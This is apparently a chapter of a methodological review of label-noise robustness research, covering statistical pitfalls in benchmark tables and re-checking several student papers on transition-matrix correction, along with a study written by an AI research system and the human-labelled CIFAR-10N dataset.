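With clean labels, most of the losses that Jana and Ghosh tested on MNIST reach between 97.7% and 98.2% accuracy. Their network cannot do much better than that on any labels, so a method that already reaches 97.6% at 10% noise can gain only about half a point more. Methods of different quality therefore get similar scores near this limit.

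Accuracies near the ceiling can hide large differences between losses, as MAE shows. With clean labels, MAE trails GCE with q = 0.7 by 0.3 points on MNIST, 8.2 on Fashion-MNIST and 45.9 on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy never rises above chance. MAE trains slowly and unreliably, which is a serious weakness, but on MNIST alone the two losses would look equal.

Error ratios are a little easier to compare across noise rates than differences in accuracy, but they do not make small differences any more certain. At 50% noise on MNIST, GCE misclassifies 4.93% of the images and MAE 4.12%, so MAE makes 16% fewer errors. At 20% noise, GCE makes 4% fewer errors than MAE.

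### Why the table needs a zero-noise column

The zero-noise column shows how much a method reduces accuracy when the labels are correct. Trimmed cross-entropy, another loss in the comparison, excludes a fixed share of the training examples, those with the highest losses. With a 20% share on Fashion-MNIST, it scored 87.7% at 10% noise and 86.3% at 20%, close to the best losses. With clean labels, it scored 30.9%, a failure that a table starting at 10% noise would not have shown. In that case, the excluded examples were all correctly labelled and probably included most of several harder classes.

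The zero-noise column also helps separate noise tolerance from general quality. A new method may use a better network, more augmentation or the combined predictions of two networks, any of which would raise accuracy on clean labels too. If it leads by three points at both zero and 40% noise, it is a better classifier, but the table gives no evidence that it handles wrong labels better. The main CIFAR table in *LongReMix* starts at 20% noise, where LongReMix beats DivideMix by 96.3% to 96.1%. Without a zero-noise column, readers can't tell whether that lead has anything to do with the noise.

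### When the gain grows because the baseline fails

Authors often point out that their method's advantage grows with the noise rate. On Fashion-MNIST, GCE with q = 0.7 trails the cross-entropy baseline by 1.3 points at zero noise, but leads it by 6.7 points at 10% noise and 21.4 at 50%. The lead grew between 10% and 50% noise because the baseline lost 18 points while GCE lost 3.5.

Such growth is evidence of robustness if the baseline is fair. But this baseline trained for 250 epochs with nothing to stop it from memorising wrong labels, and stopping earlier would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Jana and Ghosh chose 250 epochs because that was enough for their own method to train stably.

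A method's accuracy gain can also grow with the noise rate simply because the baseline makes more errors, even if the method always removes the same fraction of them. For example, a method that removes a third of the baseline's errors gains half a point when the baseline scores 98.5% and ten points when the baseline scores 70%.

A medical-imaging study from October 2026 includes both a weak comparison of this kind and a much better one. Epa, Epa and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits*, passed each image through a pretrained network whose weights stayed fixed, compressed the result to eight numbers, and classified these with a small quantum circuit simulated on an ordinary computer. They compared this model with published methods, and also with a control that replaces only the circuit with an ordinary network layer of similar size.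 Results on PathMNIST with symmetric noise, in per cent:

| Model | Clean | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three published methods | – | 80.2 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Control with ordinary layer | 90.9 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 79.0 |
| Model with quantum circuit | 90.9 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 89.8 |

Epa and colleagues report that their model's lead over the best published method grows from 10.6 to 31.8 points across the range of noise rates, and they present this as a sign that their mechanism works. The lead grows because the published method loses 22.2 points over that range while the new model loses 1.0. The researchers copied the published scores from an earlier paper and say they have not established that the methods had equal training budgets, pretrained networks or tuning.

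The published scores also look weak beside other results for the same images. In the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, ordinary cross-entropy reached 93.0% on PathMNIST at the same nominal noise rate when the epoch was chosen on a noisy validation split. The networks and training differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the best competitor's 58.0% is clearly a weak baseline.

Comparison with the control is far more informative. The control beats the best published method by 21 points at 50% noise, so about two thirds of the circuit model's 31.8-point lead over that method does not come from the circuit. The remaining 10.8 points are better evidence for the circuit, because the two models are equally accurate with clean labels and differ in only one layer. Even this gap may depend on how long the models are trained. When Epa and colleagues trained both for 60 epochs on 10,000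 PathMNIST images, the control lost 6.5 points after its peak and the circuit model lost 2.5.

PathMNIST is also the most favourable of the paper's six image sets. According to the text, the gap over the control grows steadily with noise on every set, but the table contradicts this for two of them. On DermaMNIST, the gap is −0.4 points with clean labels, then −0.6, +0.6 and 0.0 as the noise increases. On OrganCMNIST, it is +1.9 with clean labels, then −1.5, −0.2 and +3.3.

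With instance-dependent noise, the paper compares its model with only one entry from the benchmark of Ma and colleagues. At a 20% noise rate, that entry is ahead on all four datasets. At 50%, the new model leads on PathMNIST by 79.3% to 76.3%, but 76.3% matches the benchmark's cross-entropy baseline, and SCE, a robust loss in the same benchmark, scored 90.4%. The choice of comparison may therefore explain why the new model's advantage again appears to grow with noise.

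### Many comparisons in one table

A table with five noise rates and four competitors allows twenty comparisons with the new method. If all the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, twenty tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 64% of the time, and five tests would do so 23% of the time. Tests on the same dataset are correlated, so the true rates are usually lower, but they are still above 5%.

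The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and is never less sensitive. For m tests at the 0.05 level, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If tests at five noise rates give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20, four differences are significant without correction. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01 leaves one. Holm's thresholds begin 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, which leaves two. Both corrections remain valid when the tests are correlated.

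Demšar (2006) reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found many that drew conclusions from a matrix of pairwise tests, such as McNemar's, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Label-noise papers often run no tests and print the highest score in each column in bold, which also makes it easy to mistake chance differences for real ones.

The risk is greater when a table includes many settings of one method. Jana and Ghosh list about thirty settings of rSDNet beside thirteen rows for older losses, and mark the best score in each column. On MNIST, the best rSDNet setting beats GCE with q = 0.7 by 0.12 points at 20% noise, and a different setting is best at 30%, where it leads by 0.08 points. Two copies of the same loss differed by up to 0.10 points, so the best of thirty could easily gain that much by luck. The best setting at 20% noise has β = 0 and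 λ = −0.8, which makes it GCE with q = 0.8. GCE might therefore have had the best score in that column if the table had included more than two values of q.

### Noise rates are not independent datasets

To compare several methods over many datasets, researchers often use the Friedman test. It ranks the methods on each dataset and asks whether their average ranks differ by more than random ordering would produce. If they do, the Nemenyi test shows which pairs differ. With k methods and N datasets, two average ranks must be at least this far apart:

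**critical difference = c × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))**

The constant c depends on k and the significance level, and is 2.29 for four methods at the 10% level. A larger N makes smaller differences significant, so whether a difference is significant can depend on what counts as a dataset.

Suppose two methods are equally good in general, but one is better suited to the photographs in CIFAR-10. That method may lead at every noise rate, because every comparison uses the same images, test set, network and probably most of the same settings. In five independent experiments between equal methods, the same method would win all five only one time in sixteen, but this would happen every time if the results always moved together. Testing at 21%, 22% and 23% as well could make the result look even stronger without showing anything about other images.

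Cordeiro and colleagues compared LongReMix with three earlier methods, ELR+, DivideMix and M-correction, using the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. They used best accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and WebVision, a set of web images, and counted the noise rates separately, as "10 different independent experiments". They reported a critical difference of 1.26 and concluded that LongReMix was significantly better than all three earlier methods.

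The published accuracies allow a rough check. Ten columns have figures for ELR+ and at least two of the other methods: five on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and one on WebVision. M-correction has no WebVision score and is assumed to rank last there.

| Method | Average rank, 10 experiments | Average rank, 3 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LongReMix | 1.0 | 1 |
| ELR+ | 2.3 | 2 |
| DivideMix | 2.7 | 3 |
| M-correction | 4.0 | 4 |
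| Critical difference | 1.32 | 2.42 |

For ten experiments, the formula gives a critical difference of 1.32. The published value, 1.26, is the one for eleven experiments. LongReMix leads ELR+ by 1.3 ranks, which is significant under the published value but not under the value for ten. The test may have used different figures from those printed, since ranks this consistent would give a Friedman p-value of about 0.000005, and the paper reports 0.0035.

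The larger problem is the number of experiments. The last column averages each method's accuracies within a dataset before ranking, which leaves only three results per method, one per dataset, and gives a critical difference of 2.42. LongReMix still ranks first on all three datasets, but only its lead over M-correction is significant.

The Nemenyi test is arguably too strict here, because it covers all six pairs of methods and only three are relevant to the paper. According to *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* (2008), Demšar made a similar point and favoured tests that compare a new method with each existing one. Applying Bonferroni's correction to those three comparisons lowers the critical difference to 1.23 for ten experiments, which would make the lead over ELR+ significant. If the three datasets are counted instead, the critical difference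 is 2.24, and the leads over ELR+ and DivideMix remain too small to be significant. The way of counting experiments therefore matters more than the choice of test.

Ranks also hide how uncertain some wins are. On CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, LongReMix scored 79.9 ± 2.7% over three runs, and the copied score for ELR+ is 78.7%. The 95% interval for LongReMix extends 6.7 points either way, but the rank test counts this as a full win. At 20% noise, the spread for LongReMix is only 0.1 points.

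*Importance Reweighting for Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2020) tested a method that uses a small set of trusted labels to reweight the untrusted ones, on 20 non-image tabular datasets with two classes each. It averaged each dataset's accuracy over all noise levels and trusted-set sizes before applying the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. Each dataset therefore counted once (N = 20), which is the more defensible way to count. The method ranked first for both types of noise tested.

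With labels corrupted at random, however, its lead over plain training on all the labels was not significant. To find out why, Nodet and colleagues tested each combination of noise level and trusted-set size separately, using the 20 datasets as the sample. Their method was significantly better when the untrusted labels were poor. Plain training was significantly better when those labels were nearly all correct and there were few trusted ones. They mention no correction for the number of tests, so an isolated result could be due to chance, but the results form a consistent pattern. They attribute the lack of an overall win mainly to the low-noise settings. The same method might have been significantly better overall if the average had included fewer of those settings.

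## Published small-scale studies re-examined

Five small studies from the University of Sydney, published between 2021 and 2025, have many of the problems described so far. They compare noise-tolerant methods on a few classes of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and report enough numbers for a reader to check many of their conclusions.

### One course, five papers

The earliest of the five studies is *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels*. *Establishment of Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Yang, Teng and Mangos) followed in 2022. *Robustness of Classification Algorithm in the Face of Label Noise* (Zhao, Kang and Han) and *Analyze the Robustness of Classifiers under Label Noise* (Zeng, Xu and Tian) both appeared in 2023. The latest is *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

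Only Liu and colleagues say where the data came from: the teaching team of a course, COMP5328, handed out three datasets. The other four papers use sets with the same names, so theirs almost certainly came from the same course. But the contents changed between the 2023 papers and the 2025 one:

| Set | Papers | Classes | Training and validation images | Test images | Chance of correct label; wrong labels | Margin |
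|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST0.3 | 2023 | 3 | 18,000 | 3,000 | 0.7; 0.3, 0 | 0.4 |
| FashionMNIST0.3 | 2025 | 4 | 24,000 | 4,000 | 0.7; 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| FashionMNIST0.5 | 2021–2023 | 3 | 18,000 | 3,000 | 0.5; 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| FashionMNIST0.6 | 2021–2023 | 3 | 18,000 | 3,000 | 0.4; 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| FashionMNIST0.6 | 2025 | 4 | 24,000 | 4,000 | 0.4; 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR | 2021–2023 | 3 | 15,000 | 3,000 | not given to students | – |
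| CIFAR | 2025 | 4 | 20,000 | 4,000 | not given to students | – |

The number in each dataset's name is the share of training labels that are wrong, and the test labels are clean. The sizes show that the sets contain every image of the chosen classes. According to Zeng and colleagues, the three-class versions contain either T-shirts, trousers and "skirts" (presumably Fashion-MNIST's dresses) or airplanes, cars and cats. Most of these classes are easy to tell apart.

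Adding a fourth class doubles the margin of FashionMNIST0.6, because the same 60% of wrong labels is spread over three wrong classes instead of two. By the rough estimate in the section on difficulty, telling the correct label from a wrong one takes 15 similar images instead of 70. An accuracy of 90% is therefore easier to reach on the 2025 set than on the earlier one.

The CIFAR set changed even more. *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* and Yang and colleagues estimate that between 55% and 58% of its labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate about 10%, with nearly all of the wrong labels moved to the next class. The uncorrected baseline scored about 54% in the 2021 paper and 83.6% in the 2025 paper, and a reader who knew only the set's name might mistake this difference for progress.

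Four of the groups ran every experiment ten times, and Yang and colleagues ran theirs five times, more than the three runs still common in research papers. All the groups reported standard deviations and tested their matrix estimators on datasets with known matrices before relying on them for CIFAR. None reported test accuracy after training on the same images with clean labels, so it is unclear how much the noise reduced accuracy.

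### The baselines differ more than the methods

These results on FashionMNIST0.6 are average test accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation over runs. LeNet and AlexNet are older convolutional networks with five and eight layers, and ResNet-18 is a newer one with 18.

| Paper | Classifier | Baseline | Correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* | Convolutional network or ResNet-18 | about 82 | Forward or reweighting | about 86 |
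| Yang and colleagues | LeNet | 75.6 ± 4.1 | Backward | 86.5 ± 1.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | AlexNet | 82.3 ± 3.1 | Backward | 85.9 ± 2.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Logistic regression | 54.3 ± 0.8 | Predictions multiplied by T | 54.3 ± 0.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Random forest | 63.1 ± 0.8 | Predictions multiplied by T | 63.0 ± 0.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Network A, raw pixels | 70.6 ± 8.2 | Reweighting | 76.6 ± 7.7 |
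| Zeng and colleagues | Network A, scaled pixels | 88.4 ± 1.7 | Reweighting | 89.6 ± 1.0 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Network B, scaled pixels | 83.2 ± 4.0 | Backward | 87.6 ± 1.8 |
| Liu and colleagues (four classes) | ResNet-18 | 89.7 ± 1.7 | Forward | 90.5 ± 0.9 |
| Liu and colleagues (four classes) | Fully connected | 88.8 ± 1.2 | Forward | 91.1 ± 0.6 |

On the three-class set, baseline accuracy ranges from 54% to 88%, and no correction adds more than 11 points. The best baseline, network A with scaled pixels, beats every corrected classifier from the other papers, as well as network B with backward correction from the same paper.

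Zeng and colleagues trained network A on raw and on scaled pixels, each with and without reweighting. Scaling divides each pixel value by 255, so that it lies between 0 and 1. It raised the baseline from 70.6% to 88.4%, a gain of 17.8 points (±5.9). Reweighting added 6.0 points (±7.5) with raw pixels and 1.2 points (±1.3) with scaled ones. The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals that treat the runs as independent. Only the effect of scaling is clearly established, because both intervals for reweighting include zero.

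Zeng and colleagues conclude that scaling makes the model more robust to label noise. That may be true, but large inputs also tend to make training unstable even with clean labels, and the standard deviation of 8.2 points suggests that some runs with raw pixels trained poorly. Training on clean labels with and without scaling would have distinguished the two explanations. The four-way design is still the most informative in the five papers, because comparing only the raw baseline with the scaled, reweighted network would have made the whole 19-point gain appear to come from reweighting.

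The paper's row labels can also mislead anyone collecting scores. The row "Top1 Acc" gives 80.4% for the raw baseline, while the row "Accuracy" gives the ordinary figure of 70.6%. The first figure is higher because its formula also counts true negatives. A T-shirt misclassified as a dress is wrong for those two classes but counts as a correct "not trousers". With three classes and ordinary accuracy a, this measure equals (1 + 2a)/3, which reproduces the printed values and gives 56% for random guessing.

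Zhao and colleagues conclude that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are more robust than logistic regression. The forest was more accurate by 9.1 points on FashionMNIST0.3 and by 8.8 on FashionMNIST0.6, and both classifiers lost about 33 points between the two sets. The forest is the better classifier on these images, but the results don't show that it loses less accuracy as noise increases.

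### Two gains over five runs

Yang and colleagues report two large improvements from backward correction:

| Comparison | Baseline (%) | Corrected (%) | Difference (points) | 95% half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, FashionMNIST0.6 | 75.63 ± 4.13 | 86.53 ± 1.22 | +10.9 | 5.1 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR | 51.44 ± 8.21 | 59.73 ± 4.05 | +8.3 | 10.1 |

The half-widths come from Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances. The LeNet gain is significant (p ≈ 0.003) and remains so after Bonferroni correction for the paper's six comparisons. The AlexNet gain is nearly as large, but the baseline's accuracy varied twice as much between runs, and the gain does not reach the 5% level (p ≈ 0.09). The other four gains range from 0.1 to 3.7 points, and none is significant.

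The paper's text contradicts its own table. According to the text, backward correction had no positive effect on FashionMNIST0.6 or CIFAR, but the table shows gains of 3 to 11 points there. The text also reports some effect for AlexNet on FashionMNIST0.5, where the gain is 0.2 points. Finally, it states that the correction made accuracy more volatile, but the standard deviation fell in five of the six comparisons. The discussion may describe an earlier set of runs.

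Even the significant gain of 10.9 points may not come from the correction. Yang and colleagues mention that networks with backward correction needed a lower learning rate. This is because the inverse matrix makes updates much larger than usual. For the three-class FashionMNIST0.6, it has 7 on the diagonal and −3 elsewhere, so the loss for an image labelled 0 becomes 7L₀ − 3L₁ − 3L₂. The baseline therefore trained at a higher learning rate, and its accuracy varied by four points between runs. At the lower rate, the baseline might have recovered part of the gain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison requires tuning each model properly, which they lacked the time and computing power to do.

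### Noisy validation scores that match the formula

Zhao and colleagues print accuracy on noisy validation labels beside accuracy on clean test labels, which few papers do. This allows a check of the formula from the section on validation splits. For three classes and 60% symmetric noise, it predicts a noisy accuracy of 30% plus a tenth of the clean accuracy. They trained the uncorrected classifiers afresh in two later experiments, so there are three sets of figures:

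| Classifier | Clean test accuracy (%) | Predicted noisy accuracy (%) | Measured noisy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.27 | 35.43 | 35.23 |
| Random forest | 63.11 | 36.31 | 35.85 |
| Logistic regression, second experiment | 55.59 | 35.56 | 35.46 |
| Random forest, second experiment | 62.55 | 36.26 | 35.41 |
| Logistic regression, third experiment | 55.40 | 35.54 | 35.24 |
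| Random forest, third experiment | 62.49 | 36.25 | 35.56 |

The logistic regression scores are within 0.3 points of the prediction, and the forest's scores are 0.5 to 0.8 points below it. Each score is an average over ten random splits, but all the splits use the same 18,000 noisy labels. The standard error for that many labels is about 0.4 points, so the largest gap is about two standard errors.

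In the second experiment, where the margin was 0.1, noisy validation accuracy would have favored the wrong classifier. The forest was seven points more accurate on clean labels but scored slightly lower on noisy ones, even averaged over ten splits of 3,600 images. In the other two experiments, the forest scored higher on noisy labels, but only by 0.6 and 0.3 points.

FashionMNIST0.3 has pair-flip noise, so a correct prediction matches the noisy label 70% of the time, an error in the flip direction matches it 30% of the time, and any other error never does. Logistic regression scored 87.39% against clean labels and 64.44% against noisy ones. Correct predictions account for 61.2 points of the noisy score. The remaining 3.3 points imply that about 11% of all predictions were errors in the flip direction, out of a total error rate of 12.6%, so the classifier had learned the flips and repeated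 them on new images.

The same figures give a rough noise rate for the three-class CIFAR set, where Zhao and colleagues' forest scored 48.77% on the clean test labels and 35.57% on the noisy validation labels. If the noise is symmetric, the margin is about 0.15 and the noise rate about 57%, in line with the matrix estimates from the 2021 and 2022 papers.

### Why multiplying by the matrix changed nothing

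Zhao and colleagues trained their classifiers on the noisy labels without correction. At test time they multiplied each vector of predicted probabilities by the transition matrix and chose the class with the highest value. On FashionMNIST0.6, logistic regression scored 54.27% with and without the multiplication, with the same standard deviation to four decimal places. They suggest that the multiplication didn't help because the dataset may be too complex and its classes too similar. But it did help on FashionMNIST0.3, which apparently uses the same images.

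The cause is the symmetry of the matrix. If a classifier gives class i the probability pᵢ, the multiplication turns it into

**0.4pᵢ + 0.3(1 − pᵢ) = 0.3 + 0.1pᵢ**

For symmetric noise with any positive margin, the new score rises with pᵢ, so the classes stay in the same order and the top class cannot change unless there is an exact tie, which rounding can break differently after the multiplication. Ties occur in a forest because its probabilities are averages over a limited number of trees. They probably explain why the forest's accuracy fell from 63.11% to 62.99%, a difference of fewer than four test images in 3,000.

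With pair flip, the multiplication can correct mistakes. On FashionMNIST0.3, it raised logistic regression from 87.4% to 93.5% and the forest from 96.5% to 98.2%. Suppose that a classifier gives a picture of class 0 the probabilities 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02, so that class 1 narrowly wins. If the picture really showed class 1, about 30% of similar pictures would carry the label 2, but the classifier gives that label only 2%. The multiplication compares the prediction with the expected mix of labels for each class:

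- class 0: 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.49
- class 1: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.36
- class 2: 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.16

Class 0 now wins. Under symmetric noise, the wrong labels are equally common whatever the class, so they offer no such clue.

An estimated matrix is rarely exactly symmetric, and the multiplication can then lower accuracy. With the matrix that Zhao and colleagues estimated for FashionMNIST0.6, an undecided prediction of one third for each class gets scores of 0.334, 0.341 and 0.325. This favours class 1 and can change the predicted class when a prediction is nearly undecided, as many are under such heavy noise. The forest's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 59.0%.

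The inverse matrix also keeps the order, since it turns pᵢ into 10pᵢ − 3. Yang and colleagues give the standard formula for a corrected training loss, but their diagram shows the inverse matrix multiplying the network's output. If their code only did this multiplication after training, it could not have changed any prediction on FashionMNIST0.6, and the LeNet gain would have to come from something else, such as the learning rate.

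### Matrices estimated with clean test labels

The CIFAR set came without a matrix, so each group had to estimate one. Zeng and colleagues trained a network on the noisy labels, ran it on the test images, and averaged its predicted probabilities within each true class, which requires the clean test labels. They then trained corrected classifiers with the resulting matrix and tested them on the same test images.

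The direct leak is small, since a three-by-three matrix has only six free entries and the test set has 3,000 labels. The bigger problem is that a user with only noisy data could not apply the method, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge.

The estimate is also biased when the network classifies poorly. On Fashion-MNIST it came close to the supplied matrices. On CIFAR, where a small network reached only 43% accuracy, every entry came out between 0.31 and 0.37, and for two of the three classes the estimate made a wrong label look the most common. A network that can't recognise a class gives its images nearly the same probabilities as images from the other classes, so the estimate mixes the network's confusion with the label noise. The group found the matrix too close to non-invertible for backward correction, so they first blended it with the identity matrix. The corrected network then scored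 56.5%, slightly below the baseline's 57.6%.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the matrix from the noisy training data ten times and kept the estimate that most improved the classifier's accuracy. They don't say which labels they used to measure the improvement. If they used the test labels, the final scores are too favourable.

The matrix printed for CIFAR is probably the FashionMNIST0.6 estimate, because subtracting the true FashionMNIST0.6 matrix from it gives exactly the errors listed for that estimate. The matrix printed under FashionMNIST0.6 contains two entries from the FashionMNIST0.3 estimate, and the CIFAR estimate seems to have been lost in copying. The paper by Yang and colleagues has a similar error, since two rows of its FashionMNIST0.5 matrix sum to 1.1 instead of 1. It would be safer to take the matrices from more than one of the papers when rebuilding these experiments.

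### Does a failed correction mean a wrong matrix?

In *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels*, forward correction and reweighting improved accuracy on FashionMNIST0.6 but not on FashionMNIST0.5, where the baseline and both corrected networks scored about 91%. The paper concludes that the matrix supplied for FashionMNIST0.5 may be inaccurate.

A simpler explanation is that there was little left to correct. Every class has a margin of 0.2 and 6,000 training images, so a network trained without correcting for the noise can learn the right classes. Other groups also gained almost nothing on this set once their baselines were good. LeNet's accuracy rose from 91.96% to 92.07% with backward correction, and the accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' network A, with scaled pixels, rose from 93.7% to 93.9% with reweighting.

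But the paper may have used the matrix the wrong way round. The supplied matrix for FashionMNIST0.5 has the rows (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Its rows and its columns both sum to one, so nothing in the numbers shows whether the true classes run down the side or across the top. The three groups' estimates help to settle this. An estimate's rows sum to one if the rows stand for the true classes, and its columns do if the columns stand for them:

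| Flip (true class → label) | 0→1 | 0→2 | 1→0 | 1→2 | 2→0 | 2→1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied matrix, rows as true classes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Supplied matrix, columns as true classes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Estimate in *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Yang and colleagues, LeNet | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
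| Zeng and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

All three estimates are consistent with the columns being the true classes. The 2021 paper compares its estimate with the supplied matrix as if the rows were the true classes, and its forward correction formula uses the same convention. If its code did too, forward correction used a transposed matrix on FashionMNIST0.5. The matrix for FashionMNIST0.6 is symmetric, so transposing it changes nothing. This difference between the datasets would produce the pattern the paper reports.

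A classifier trained with the transposed matrix would still be usable. For a clear image of class 0, the best fit to the noisy labels would give class 0 a probability of about 0.68 and class 1 about 0.32, instead of 1 and 0. The top prediction would still be correct, but by a smaller margin. Only the code could confirm that the matrix was transposed.

The paper also cites T-revision in support of its conclusion. T-revision learns small additions to a given matrix while training the classifier, and it raised accuracy on FashionMNIST0.5 to about 93%. But it increased all nine entries by 0.02 to 0.04, so the rows sum to more than one and the matrix is no closer to the estimates. The gain probably came from the extra training.

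Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that accuracy is a poor test of a matrix. They tried two variants of T-revision on the four-class FashionMNIST0.6. With ResNet-18, the Alpha variant ended with a matrix whose relative error from the true one was only 3%, and it scored 91.5% accuracy. The Softmax variant ended with a relative error of 43% and scored 91.8%. A matrix with 0.25 in every entry, which describes completely random labels, would have a relative error of only 33%. Forward correction with the true matrix scored 90.5%, lower than both variants.

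The small standard deviations for T-revision, 0.1 to 0.2 points, may not reflect how much the whole procedure varies. The ten revised matrices are identical to more than ten decimal places, so the runs apparently started from the same estimate and barely changed it.

### Correction with the exact matrix

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* tested forward correction with the exact transition matrix, training on noisy CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs instead of the 120 it used elsewhere. The corrected network's accuracy peaked early, above that of the uncorrected network, and then fell until the two were level. Because the matrix was exact, errors in it cannot have caused the fall.

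The paper explains the early advantage by assuming that a network learns the true probabilities of the labels and memorises nothing. A network trained with forward correction then recovers the clean probabilities, while an uncorrected network learns the noisy ones. With positive margins, the two networks' top predictions differ only for ambiguous images. Few images of T-shirts, trousers and dresses can be ambiguous, which is another reason to expect little from correction on FashionMNIST0.5.

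The later fall comes from memorisation, as Zhang and Sabuncu's objection to forward correction predicts for symmetric noise. The new paper extends the argument to other matrices. For a memorised image with the noisy label j, the corrected loss is lowest when the network is certain of the class with the largest entry in column j. The paper gives this example:

| True class | Labelled bird | Labelled dog | Labelled cat |
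|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The largest entry in the "dog" column is for birds, so a corrected network that has memorised the noisy labels predicts "bird" for every image labelled "dog". It also predicts "dog" for every image labelled "cat", and never predicts "cat". It would be right on 95% of birds, 35% of dogs and no cats, an average of 43%. Without correction, it would repeat the noisy labels and be right 41% of the time. The correction fixes some wrong labels but also changes some right ones, and its net effect on accuracy depends entirely on the matrix.

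In all the matrices supplied to the Sydney students, the largest entry of each column is on the diagonal, so forward correction should have no lasting advantage on any of their Fashion-MNIST sets. Yang and colleagues began with 15 epochs, and Zeng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues stopped early, so their gains came before memorisation, and longer training could have erased them. In the 2026 paper's own CIFAR-10 comparison, with 120 epochs, forward correction differed from plain cross-entropy by at most 0.4 points at four symmetric noise rates. With 40% asymmetric noise, forward correction reached 87.2% and cross-entropy 85.0%.

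That paper also finds that forward correction improves the network's probabilities more reliably than its top answers. Liu and colleagues' results agree. On the four-class FashionMNIST0.6, forward correction raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.8 points, which is not significant, but cut the average test loss from 1.01 to 0.32. Without correction, a network that has learned the noisy labels perfectly gives the right class a probability of 0.4, for a loss of −ln 0.4, or 0.92, even if its top answer is always right. Liu and colleagues also report that the robust losses improved test loss much more than accuracy.

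### A study written by an AI system

*Unveiling the Impact of Label Noise on Model Calibration in Deep Learning*, reproduced in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, is also about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An AI system called The AI Scientist produced the manuscript, from the idea to the write-up. People selected the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them.

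The system hypothesised that label noise makes networks overconfident. The figures from Liu and colleagues show the opposite when training stops early. Their uncorrected ResNet-18 classified about 90% of the test images correctly, but its loss of 1.01 means that it typically gave the correct class a probability of only about 0.36. Overconfidence comes later, when the network has memorised the noisy labels and gives nearly every answer a probability close to 1. An experiment on this question therefore needs to measure calibration throughout training. The system's plan did list some real limitations, including that small test sets make calibration scores unreliable and that synthetic noise may not resemble real errors.

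The manuscript was one of three that the team submitted to a 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance, though not the one on label noise. The team also annotated the manuscripts. One annotation, mentioned near the start, changes the noise-free accuracy from 85% to 75%. Every noisy score is compared with the noise-free one, and this ten-point error is as large as the biggest gain from correction in the Sydney papers.

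The accepted manuscript, on a different topic, had errors that readers could not find from the text alone. When the team regenerated its data, about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training set. The manuscript also states that adding an attention mechanism made little difference, although its figure shows much higher accuracy with it. The paper finds that manuscripts improve with newer underlying models, so these errors are weak evidence of what current systems would produce.

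## Whether rankings hold for human label errors and other images

In LNMBench, the methods that did best on naturally noisy labels were not the ones that did best on synthetic noise, but the images also differed, so the cause is unclear. Testing whether a ranking on synthetic noise predicts the ranking on real errors requires similar images with both kinds of noise, and clean labels to count the errors. Two projects from around 2020 provide these, one with labels from human workers and the other with pictures from image search.

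### Human labels for CIFAR

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images again. Each image went to three workers. A task of ten images paid three cents and took 47 seconds on average. The result, CIFAR-10N, has five sets of labels for the same images:

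| Label set | Label used for each image | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Majority of the three (a random one if all differ) | 9.03% |
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | First, second or third worker's label | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
| Worst | A wrong label if any worker gave one | 40.21% |

Wei and colleagues reached the 40% error rate in the worst set by using the clean labels to pick out workers' mistakes. The errors are therefore human, but no group of workers made them at that rate. The rate also varies from 30% to 59% across the ten batches of images sent to workers, so a small subset taken from one batch could have almost twice as much noise as a subset from another.

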